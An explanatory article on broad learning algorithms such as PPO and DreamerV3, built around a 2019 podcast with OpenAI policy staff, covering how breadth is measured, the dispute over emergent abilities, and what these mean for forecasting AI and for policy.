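# Broad-spectrum learning algorithms, unpredictable policy consequences, and forecasting AI five to twenty years ahead

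## The claim, its origin and the terms it needs

A broad-spectrum learning algorithm is a training method that performs well on many unrelated tasks, such as controlling a robot, playing a video game or processing text, with little change for each task. The claim about policy is that an improvement to such a method may have effects in many places at once, and that legislators may struggle to prepare for effects that the engineers themselves did not expect.

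The claim took this form in *OpenAI on publication norms, malicious uses of AI, and general-purpose learning algorithms*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours Podcast published on 19 March 2019. 80,000 Hours is a non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. "General-purpose" in the episode's title means the same as "broad-spectrum".

### The 2019 interview

Rob Wiblin, then the organisation's director of research, spoke for nearly three hours with three people who worked on policy at OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco. Jack Clark, the policy director, had covered neural networks as a journalist for Bloomberg and wrote a weekly newsletter, Import AI. Miles Brundage was a research scientist on the policy team who had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Amanda Askell, also a research scientist, had recently finished a doctorate in philosophy and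 was studying how rival AI developers might avoid a dangerous race.

They recorded the conversation on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model (a system that continues a text by predicting the next word). OpenAI withheld the full version for fear of misuse. The announcement caused an argument on Twitter, and at least two of the guests were posting there during the recording.

Wiblin asked what capabilities AI was likely to develop over the next five, 10, 15 and 20 years. A capability is something a system can do at a stated level of reliability, whether or not anyone uses it for that. He also asked how the guests divided their attention between the next couple of years and the next couple of decades. That question is about planning horizons, meaning how many years ahead a policy or forecast looks. Much of the rest of the conversation concerned malicious uses of AI, publication norms,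 arms races, the military, and careers in the field.

In one exchange, Wiblin found it surprising that OpenAI had used the same algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to train both Dactyl, which turns objects in a human-like robot hand, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team video game Dota 2 well enough to beat human players. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Clark's explanation, which he called cartoonish, was that a hand has 20 or 30 joints to move and a Dota 2 player has 10 to 20 main actions to choose from. Both tasks, he said, also require the software to act on partial information, because the fingers cannot feel the whole object and the players cannot see the whole map.

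Wiblin then asked whether this was a fact about learning in general or whether controlling a hand and playing computer games just happen to be similar. He reasoned that if most tasks are computationally similar, one learning process might eventually learn to do nearly everything people do, and progress could be quick. Clark replied that he expected the similarity to hold as a general rule over time, and that he saw the same trend in several branches of machine learning.

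The phrase "broad-spectrum" appears in the show notes, now titled *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, in a passage that paraphrases Clark. Nobody uses it in the transcript that 80,000 Hours published with the episode. Clark's word was "robust", by which he meant that the algorithm can be applied to many different problems without much tuning and will do passably from the start.

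The paraphrase also strengthens his remark about prediction. Clark said that inventions like PPO, and ever larger language models, would enable vast numbers of uses, "some of which we can't predict". In the notes, this becomes a claim that such software will have unpredictable *consequences* that add to the difficulties of AI policy. The two claims are close but not equivalent, because a use that nobody predicted may have familiar consequences, as when someone finds a new way to produce junk mail.

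The notes and the transcript also differ, to a lesser degree, on the effort involved. According to the notes, Clark emphasised that the algorithm was not easy to create. In the transcript, he says that it was not easy to get the algorithm to work on both tasks, and that real robotic hardware had been a humbling experience for OpenAI. His caveat is directly relevant to what "little task-specific change" means in practice.

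Brundage applied the point to language, saying that a model like GPT-2 gets its strength from learning on huge amounts of varied text. He said nobody yet knew how to build a competent language system that was confined to one topic and had no potential for misuse. Askell commented on timing rather than on the algorithms. She said a challenge that arrives quickly and without warning is much harder to meet than one that leaves years to build institutions.

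### The argument in five premises

No one in the interview sets out an argument from start to finish. The following reconstruction joins the show notes to remarks that stand far apart in the transcript:

1. The same learning methods solve more and more tasks.
2. So one advance can bring new capabilities in many fields, including some that nobody was looking for.
3. So the consequences for policy are harder to foresee than those of single-purpose tools.
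4. Laws and institutions take years to build.
5. So policy needs forecasts that reach five to twenty years ahead, as well as forecasts for the next two.

Clark's evidence for the spread of common methods came partly from how researchers test their systems. They used to run each system on one test, but by 2019 they were running single systems on many, and OpenAI had tried GPT-2 on ten or eleven different tasks. Clark also used GPT-2 as his example of a capability that developers hadn't asked for. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, but staff examining the finished model found that it would summarize a long text if they typed "TLDR" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after it. It could also translate between English and French to some extent.

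The comparison with single-purpose tools comes mostly from the reconstruction. Brundage came closest to it when he contrasted a general language system with the narrow one that nobody could build. Clark's example was the first video-sharing websites, which had no learning algorithm at their centre. He said people expected entertainment and information from these sites and got both. But the sites also tied advertising revenue to videos for children aged three to five, and this led to a market that no one had decided to create, in material made to hold those children's attention.

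Clark observed that formal procedures for coordinating between laboratories would take a while to build, and that he and his colleagues relied on informal contacts in the meantime. The premise extends his remark about organisations to legislation and to lead time, policy analysts' term for the years between deciding on a policy and its taking effect.

A reader can accept one of these steps and doubt the next. Even if the same method works everywhere, engineers might have to run it afresh, at some expense, for each new field. New capabilities would then arrive one at a time, each because somebody had chosen to pay for it, and there would be fewer surprises than the argument requires. If new capabilities do arrive unannounced, policymakers might still foresee the consequences in outline, because some properties of AI hold whatever the application. Brundage named two: a trained system is easy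 to copy, and it can work far faster than a person.

The last step calls for long-range forecasts because this technology is unusually hard to foresee, but the same unpredictability makes those forecasts hard to produce. Clark himself doubted that anyone could predict much beyond the next three years. A legislature might instead compensate for slow institutions by writing laws that it can revise quickly.

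### Basic terms

A learning algorithm is a procedure that adjusts software using examples or experience, and a trained model is the software that results. To make a junk-mail filter, for example, developers run a learning algorithm over many messages that people have marked as junk or wanted, rather than writing a rule for every kind of junk. The algorithm adjusts the filter until it sorts most of the messages as people did. The same algorithm, run over labelled photographs, might produce a model that tells cats from dogs, but neither model could do the other's job. So a broad method can produce a narrow model. OpenAI's robot hand and its Dota 2 players, for instance, were trained with the same method but had different skills. GPT-2, by contrast, was a single trained model that could summarise, translate and continue a story.

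Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network is a large arrangement of simple calculations, with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how much each input counts. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. When a post office sorting machine reads a handwritten digit in a postcode, the network can take in the brightness of each dot in the image as a number. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, and the last layer produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters so that the correct digit scores higher.

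Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. People train dogs this way, without explaining which muscles to move. The dog tries various things, gets a biscuit when it sits, and sits more often. In software the reward is a number, such as points for winning a game or for turning a block to the right position. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule by which the system picks its next action, not a government policy. The middle P in PPO stands for "policy" in this sense.

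Pre-training means training a model to predict large amounts of general data before anyone fits it to a specific use. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict each next word from all the words before it, as a phone keyboard does on a smaller scale when it suggests the next word of a message. The text came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had rated well. To predict the next word of a recipe, a court report and a love letter, a model has to learn something about each, so a single training task can give it several abilities.

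Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In the interview, Wiblin cited an OpenAI estimate that the compute used for the leading models had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012. That is roughly eighteen doublings, or one every four months over the six years that Clark gave for this growth.

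A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare systems. In a driving test, for example, examiners assess every candidate on much the same manoeuvres, using the same list of faults. A pass is evidence, but not proof, that the candidate can drive competently on the road.

One measure built from such tasks shows how far AI has advanced since the interview. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports each model's task horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model should complete at a given success rate. At a 50% success rate, the task horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, according to the summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months,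 METR Study Shows* (2026). METR has since had to add much longer tasks, and its November 2026 update showed continued exponential gains on work that a computer can check, but weaker results on work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number rather than a yes or no. When a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain, the test is whether it rains on about seven in ten of the days given that number, so one dry day does not make the forecast wrong. A single forecast about AI in 2040 is therefore hard to grade, but others can inspect the record of a forecaster who has made hundreds of shorter-range predictions.

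A median forecast is the middle one when the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest. If five friends guess that a builder will need 3, 4, 6, 10 and 40 weeks to finish a kitchen, the median is 6 weeks. The average is 12.6, because the guess of 40 pulls it up. Forecasters also use the word for one person's estimate of when something will happen. Someone whose median year for an event is 2045 thinks it is as likely to happen by the end of that year as after it. Two people can share that median and still disagree about the near future. For example, one might think the event has a 5% chance of happening in the next five years, while the other thinks it has a 25% chance.

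## What makes a learning algorithm broad-spectrum

OpenAI published long technical papers on both systems Clark compared, so readers can check how similar the two problems were and how much work each one took.

### The robot hand and the video game

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes Dactyl, a system whose task was to turn a block on the palm of a robot hand until it matched a target orientation. Each success brought a new target, and a trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets in a row. The hand is a commercial model with five fingers, 24 joints and 20 motors. About twelve times a second, a neural network received 22 numbers giving the positions of the five fingertips, the position of the block and the rotation still needed. It then picked one of eleven possible movements for each motor.

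Reinforcement learning takes millions of attempts, and a real hand is slow and breaks often, so the team trained the network in a simulator. The network needed about 100 years of simulated practice, which OpenAI's computers produced in roughly 50 hours. The median trial reached 50 targets in a row in simulation and 13 on the real hand, where the ten trials ranged from 1 to 50.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base in a game that lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls one character, called a hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which five copies of one network played the five heroes. Instead of the picture on the screen, the network received about 16,000 numbers describing the state of the game, 7.5 times a second. The system learned almost entirely by playing against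 itself, and OpenAI estimated that it played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. Adjusting the network took about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, or roughly 6.7 × 10²² floating-point operations, not counting the compute used to run the games.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on 13 April 2019, a few weeks after the podcast came out. The system had lost its matches at the 2018 world championship, and OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute. OpenAI Five then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, a figure that includes 3,140 games the human players abandoned. In all of these games, players could choose from only 17 of the 117 heroes.

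Clark's estimates of 20 or 30 joints for the hand and 10 to 20 main actions for the game were close to the real figures of 20 motors and an average of 8.1 main actions available at any moment. But most actions in the game also need a target, and if every possible target is counted separately, a hero had between 8,000 and 80,000 options on average, depending on the hero. The hand had more, about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations, because each of its 20 motors had eleven possible movements.

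Neither network had to choose from a list that long, because OpenAI's engineers had split each decision into a few multiple-choice questions. For the game, the questions were which action to take, which unit to target, where to aim and how briefly to wait first. For the hand, there was one question per motor. Much of the similarity Clark described therefore came from how people had set up the problems. Andrychowicz and colleagues could have let the network output exact angles but found that fixed options worked much better.

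Clark's other parallel, that both systems act on partial information, is correct, but his explanation for the hand is not. He attributed its partial information to the limits of touch, but Dactyl didn't use touch. The team ignored the hand's touch sensors, which were hard to simulate, and tracked the fingertips and the block with cameras. The network wasn't given the block's weight and friction or the speed of the joints. It had to infer them from what happened when the hand moved, so it needed a memory. After five seconds of handling, the researchers could tell from the contents of that memory, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. OpenAI Five also needed a memory, to keep track of enemies that had moved out of sight.

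### How proximal policy optimization works

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) looked for a method that was robust in Clark's later sense of needing little tuning from problem to problem.

A system that learns by trial and error produces its own training data. If one lucky streak changes its behaviour too much, it starts to play badly, and then it has only bad play to learn from. PPO guards against this by limiting how much the system gains from any one change. It works in a loop:

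1. The network acts for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the simulator at once. The software records each situation, the action, how probable the network had made that action, and the reward.
2. A second network, the value network, estimates how much reward was still to come from each situation. The software compares this estimate with what followed. The difference is the action's advantage, which is positive if things went better than expected.
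3. The software changes the first network's parameters in small steps, so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and actions with a negative one become less likely. It can go through the same records several times.
4. It throws the records away, and the changed network starts again at step 1.

In step 3, the software tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1−e, 1+e)·A)

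The average runs over all the recorded actions. A is the action's advantage. The ratio r is the probability that the changed network gives to the action, divided by the probability that the network gave it when it acted, so r starts at 1. The constant e, commonly 0.2, sets how far r can move before the gain stops. "Clip" forces r into the range from 1 − e to 1 + e, so with e = 0.2, any r above 1.2 becomes 1.2 and any r below 0.8 becomes 0.8. "Min" takes the smaller of the two products.

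Suppose the hand had a 10% chance of bending its thumb in a certain situation, and this went well, with A = 1. After some training the chance has risen to 15%, so r = 1.5 and the first product is 1.5. Clipping reduces r to 1.2, so the second product is 1.2, and the objective uses the smaller of the two, 1.2. If the chance rose to 20%, r would be 2, but the objective would still use 1.2. Raising the chance further doesn't increase the objective, so this record no longer affects the network's updates.

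Now suppose bending the thumb went badly, with A = −1, but training on other records has raised r to 1.5 anyway. The two products are −1.5 and −1.2, and the smaller is −1.5. The formula caps only how much a change in probability can raise the objective, so this loss counts in full and training still pushes the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result earned 1. PPO with clipping (ε = 0.2) averaged 0.82. Without clipping, the same method averaged −0.39, mostly because it did far worse than random on one task.

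They also compared PPO with two established methods on 49 Atari games. PPO did best on 30 games by average score over the whole of training, a measure that favours fast learning. But by score at the end of training, ACER, one of the established methods, did best on 28 games and PPO on 19. PPO was simpler than ACER and worked on both robots and games, but it was not the best method for every task. The team also used different settings for the robots and the Atari games, so PPO still needed some tuning.

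PPO still became a standard tool. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it one of the most popular algorithms for learning from a system's own recent behaviour. OpenAI's Dota 2 team considered several options early on, and PPO was the first to make any progress.

### What the two projects shared

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained Dactyl with the same PPO code that OpenAI had used for OpenAI Five, "without any modifications", and report that it needed little tuning. People built most of the rest of each system separately for its task.

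| | Dactyl | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | PPO, e = 0.2 | PPO, e = 0.2 |
| Training system | Rapid, OpenAI's software for training on many machines | Rapid |
| Network | Has a memory; 512 memory units | Has a memory; 4,096 memory units |
| Simulator | A physics model of the hand, adjusted to match the real one | The game itself |
| Inputs | 22 numbers | About 16,000 numbers |
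| Reward | Progress towards the target angle, +5 for reaching it, −20 for a drop | Winning, plus 20 smaller rewards and penalties |
| Variation during training | Friction, weight, gravity, delays and sensor errors | Heroes and the items they bought |
| Decisions left to hand-written rules | Low-level control of the motors | Buying items, improving abilities, directing the courier |

Even some settings of the shared algorithm differed. For example, the time horizon for rewards was about 40 seconds for the hand's network and eventually 14 minutes for the game's.

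Variation in the simulator mattered most for the hand. A simulator never matches reality exactly, and a network trained in only one simulated world may learn to rely on the simulator's errors. The team therefore changed the physics at random from one practice session to the next, so that the real hand would look like one more variation. Without any randomization, the network learned to turn the block in about 3 years of simulated practice instead of 100, but when the researchers moved that network to the real hand, its median score was zero. PPO had solved the problem in the simulator, but the researchers needed knowledge of robots to make the solution work on the real hand.

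The hand-made parts of OpenAI Five mattered less, as far as anyone tested them. Team members initially used their knowledge of the game to choose the rewards, giving points for things like gold, kills and damaged towers. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded only the final result. The system learned much more slowly, but it still became good enough to beat a hand-written opponent consistently. The experiment stopped far below championship level, so it doesn't show whether the extra rewards were necessary to reach that level.

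The trained models were also much narrower than the method. When the Dactyl team replaced the block with an eight-sided prism, they had to train the network further, after which it reached a median of 5 targets on the real hand. With a ball, they never got more than a few targets in a row. The Dota 2 team had to modify their network more than twenty times in ten months as they added features and the game's makers changed the rules. They developed a technique, which they called surgery, for doing this without restarting training.

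PPO passes the test as an algorithm because the same code learned two very different skills. The projects pass less clearly, because each needed specialists, months of engineering and a simulator. The method also needed an enormous amount of practice, with a score for every attempt. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this when they guess that the same methods will solve any contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once, which describes many games but few jobs.

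### The end of the robotics team

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba revealed on a podcast in 2021 that the company had disbanded its robotics team. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*, he said the company could make enormous progress wherever it had data, and that a lack of data had held the robots back. In a statement carried by Slashdot's *OpenAI Disbands Its Robotics Research Team* (2021), a spokesperson dated the decision to October 2020 and said other approaches, such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, were bringing faster progress. In that approach, people compare a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.

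OpenAI returned to robotics in 2024. Wodecki (2024), in *OpenAI Revives Robotics Projects Following 2021 Shutdown*, found job advertisements for engineers to train language models that also handle inputs such as images, for use in other companies' robots. The Robot Report described the plan as applying generative AI to tasks such as handling objects. So the company's second attempt began with broadly trained models, whereas Dactyl's network had been trained from scratch.

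OpenAI later stopped its robotics work for about three years, even though the learning algorithm had worked on its robot hand. This would have surprised anyone who took the hand and the game in 2019 as proof that one algorithm would soon do everything, because they would have expected robots and game-playing systems to advance together.

### Four meanings of "general"

People call very different things "general" in discussions of AI, and evidence for one of them often passes as evidence for another.

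"Broad method" is another name for a broad-spectrum learning algorithm. A multi-task model is a single trained system that can do many tasks. A general-purpose technology is a technology people use across the economy. The economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg introduced the term in *General purpose technologies "Engines of growth"?* (1995), with the steam engine and the electric motor among their examples. Human-level generality means one system can do, or learn to do, roughly whatever a person can.

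None of these guarantees the others. An electric motor, for example, learns nothing and yet is in every factory.

Like PPO, DeepMind's AlphaZero is a broad method. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) gave it the rules of each game and no human games to copy. It beat the strongest existing programs at all three. But they trained a separate network for each game, so the one trained on chess could not play Go. Clark blurred this distinction in his 80,000 Hours interview when he mentioned AlphaZero as a case of researchers testing single AI systems on several benchmarks, since the researchers had tested three models trained with the same algorithm.

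GPT-2 is a multi-task model. Radford, Wu and colleagues (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019) gave it tasks just by writing text for it to continue. For example, to get an answer about a passage, they gave it the passage, some earlier questions and answers, and then the new question. This worked because the web pages in its training text contained summaries, translations and answered questions.

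GPT-2's results in 2019 were very uneven, and few of its many abilities were good enough that anyone would have paid for them. It set records on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text without being trained for those tests. But its summaries scored only slightly better than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were poor, though it was striking that it could translate at all, because the team had tried to remove pages in other languages from its training text.

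DreamerV3 is stronger evidence than PPO that a single method can work broadly. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) used one configuration for more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to video games. The algorithm learns to predict what will happen in its surroundings, then practises on its own predictions. It outperformed both PPO and methods designed for particular groups of these tasks. It also learned, without watching people play, to find diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps.

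DreamerV3 used the same settings for every task, which removes the objection about tuning. Other task-specific work remained, since each task had its own simulator and reward. In Minecraft, for example, the system earned a point for each of twelve steps toward a diamond. The researchers also trained a new model for every task, which produced more than 150 narrow models.

A frontier model of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, combines a broad method with a multi-task model. Developers pre-train it on a huge body of data, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2, and then improve it by reinforcement learning on tasks where software or people can score the answers. PPO is one way to do the second part, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes PPO's clipped objective as the starting point for its own method. When PPO trains a language model, the situation is the text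 so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. PPO's inventors had tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, so its use on language is better evidence of breadth than its use on the robot hand and Dota 2.

A learning algorithm still needs a score. It is easy to check whether a program passes its tests, but much harder to judge whether advice was wise. This may partly explain the uneven gains that METR found.

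Whether frontier models are a general-purpose technology depends on how firms use them and reorganise around them, so testing the models cannot settle the question. People also disagree about whether these models have human-level generality, and the answer depends partly on how one measures breadth.

The distinction that matters most for the policy argument is between a broad method and a multi-task model. A method like DreamerV3 yields new capabilities one task at a time, with a separate training run for each, whereas a model like GPT-2 may already have them when its training ends.

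### Measuring breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is the number of tasks on which a method works with fixed settings, as in the DreamerV3 paper. But this number depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Even 150 simulated tasks sample only what people can simulate, and fifty similar games may be a weaker test of breadth than five dissimilar jobs.

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which he called skill-acquisition efficiency. It is how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. He objected to ordinary benchmarks because a developer can get a system to do well at almost any fixed task by giving it enormous amounts of practice or by building in the answers. A high score then reflects the practice and knowledge the developer supplied, and is weak evidence of how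 the system will do on something new.

Two students may get the same mark in a language exam after 50 and 500 hours of study. Most people would expect the first to do better with a new language, unless it turned out that she had grown up speaking a related one. Chollet's formula adjusts for both hours and head start. In simplified form, each task that a system masters contributes

how different the task is from what the system has met before ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

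and the system's intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks. Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so the formula works more as a guide to designing tests than as a test.

Someone who played Dota 2 for eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three years of practice, while OpenAI Five had 45,000 years by 2019. People start with knowledge the network lacked, such as what a map and an enemy are, and Chollet's formula would count that against them. Even so, PPO learned very inefficiently, although it could learn a wide range of things.

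Chollet also created a benchmark, ARC, to test the idea with unfamiliar puzzles. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small game-like environments without instructions. The player must work out the rules, and even the goal, by trial and error. People can solve all the environments. The scoring compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need, since a system that tries everything has not learned much.

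On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that shows it the current situation, passes on its actions and decides how much of the past it can still see. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, while the Provider Adapter harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

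The model and the benchmark were the same in both cases, so the surrounding software accounts for the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. The 99.9% is the better guide to what a customer could get from Astra on similar tasks, provided that OpenAI's software works as well outside this benchmark. If the software is specific to this benchmark, it is like the item-buying rules in OpenAI Five, which people built for one task.

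By Chollet's standard, even a score of 99.9% would not show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person. The benchmark counts only actions inside each environment. It leaves out everything the model took in during pre-training and reinforcement learning, which Chollet's formula would include in the denominator. The foundation has said it is not claiming the model has reached human-level generality.

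## Why one method for many tasks makes new capabilities harder to foresee

If premise 2 is true and one advance can bring new capabilities in many fields, forecasting each field separately will underestimate the chance of a year with surprises in many of them. A simplified example shows how large the error can be.

### Many capabilities at once

Suppose that each of 20 fields has a 5% chance of a breakthrough each year, for an average of one breakthrough a year. If the fields are independent, the chance of five or more breakthroughs in the same year is about 0.3%, or about once in 400 years. Now suppose that all 20 fields depend on one learning method, which has a 5% chance each year of improving enough to produce a breakthrough in every field. The average is still one breakthrough a year, but there is now a 5% chance each year that all 20 happen together.

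The shared method makes most years easier to forecast. Someone who predicts no breakthroughs will be right 95% of the time, compared with 36% if the fields are independent. But when that forecast is wrong, it is wrong about 20 fields at once.

Real fields would fall somewhere in between. If about half of each field's 5% came from the shared method and the rest from work within the field, the chance of five or more breakthroughs in a year would be about 2.5%, still nearly ten times the figure for independent fields.

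The example fits a multi-task model like GPT-2 better than a method like DreamerV3, which needs a separate training run for each task.

Some evidence suggests that different capabilities start to appear at the same point in training. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 language models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. This threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters.

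The four benchmarks are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because two are Chinese counterparts of the other two. The steady progress on eight benchmarks also counts against any general rule that capabilities arrive together.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar mixture in results from several laboratories, with abilities appearing in clusters but not all at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's successor to GPT-2, began to do three-digit arithmetic at about the same size at which models began to unscramble words and answer questions in Persian. But across the tasks in their table that needed only a few examples in the prompt, the training compute at which an ability appeared ranged from 1.3 × 10²² to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a factor of almost 200. At the growth rate Wiblin cited in 2019, a doubling every four months, the training compute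 of leading models would take about two and a half years to grow that much.

### Gradual progress that looks sudden

A model can improve steadily at each step of a task while its score for the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Suppose a task has 50 steps, every step must be right, and an error in one step doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the 50th power.

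| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 50 steps right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 7.7% |
| 97% | 21.8% |
| 98% | 36.4% |
| 99% | 60.5% |

If a tester gave 100 such tasks to a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, the model would probably fail them all, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

This arithmetic is central to a dispute over emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

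Even a model's developers can misjudge what more scale will do. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different design. Wei and colleagues recount that Google's PaLM, which had the same general design and about three times as many parameters, later scored above chance.

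In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the suddenness came mainly from the scoring. They found that over 92% of the abilities Wei's team had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the answer matches the correct one exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

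They then rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of digits it got wrong. The answers were the same, but the sudden jump became a gradual climb. When they used more test problems, they also found that the smaller models got some right, at a rate too low for a short test to detect.

The jumps also disappeared for LaMDA, a Google language model, when the Brier score replaced the multiple-choice score. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability given to an outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't.

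Berti and colleagues object that partial credit can hide what matters about an answer. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724 instead of 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. They also question the cut-off that Schaeffer's team used for calling a jump emergent. By their calculation, scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall far below it.

The objection about partial credit matters for policy because people usually need the whole answer to be right. An invoice is wrong if any digit is wrong, for example. A jump from 1% to 80% in fully correct answers can therefore change what people use a model for, even if the accuracy of each digit rose smoothly. Schaeffer's team did show that a forecaster who tracks accuracy on the smaller steps may get a warning that the overall score doesn't give.

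In later experiments, some jumps in performance remained even when the scoring gave partial credit. Du and colleagues measured the probability their models gave to the correct exam answer, and it rose sharply only after the loss fell below a threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but they argue that this does not necessarily mean the models were getting better at the exams.

Some of the suddenness is due to chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training examples. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks able to add the longer numbers and others failing badly.

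The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. Someone who trained only one network of each size might see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on the random seed. The two clusters remained when Zhao's team replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one.

They found something similar in Qwen2.5, an existing language model. They reset part of the smallest version 80 times and trained each copy on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, all the copies scored around or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. So what the copies gained was largely the ability to answer in the right format. Training hundreds of large models from scratch would cost too much, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier models.

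Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Sun and Wang of more than 5,700 published models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is compatible with Zhao's result, because an average over many models can rise smoothly even if individual models' scores jump.

The dispute is now narrower than it was in 2023. Scoring explains many of the reported jumps, but some remain when the scoring changes. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in their literature review, *Small-Scale Experiments*. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and note that better scoring removes only some of the irregularity.

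A newer method can also predict some jumps in ability from models that seem to lack it. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made tests easier by giving models part of a worked solution. On a test of school mathematics, one family of models scored close to zero without hints until training compute reached 10²² FLOP. When shown half the words of the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP scored above 7%. The team fitted one curve to model size and amount of help, then used it to estimate how a larger model would do with no help.

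Across several model families and three mathematics and general-knowledge tests, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The team made these predictions after the larger models already existed, but left those models' scores out when fitting the curves. The method can show when a model is likely to pass a known test, but it requires that test and a set of worked solutions, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

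### Abilities found after training

Elicitation means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out a trained model's abilities. OpenAI's discovery, after training, that GPT-2 could summarise is an example. Better elicitation may reveal an ability that the original tests missed, even in a model that has been in use for months.

GPT-3 popularised few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few worked examples before the question, without changing the model's parameters. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Lu and others that tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. A tester who asked these models questions without examples would have concluded that they could do very little. Berti's team doubts that the finding still holds for newer models, which do far better on hard tests.

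Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. According to Wei and colleagues, it did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems until models reached about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters. Similarly, training on tasks phrased as instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but helped models with about 100 billion.

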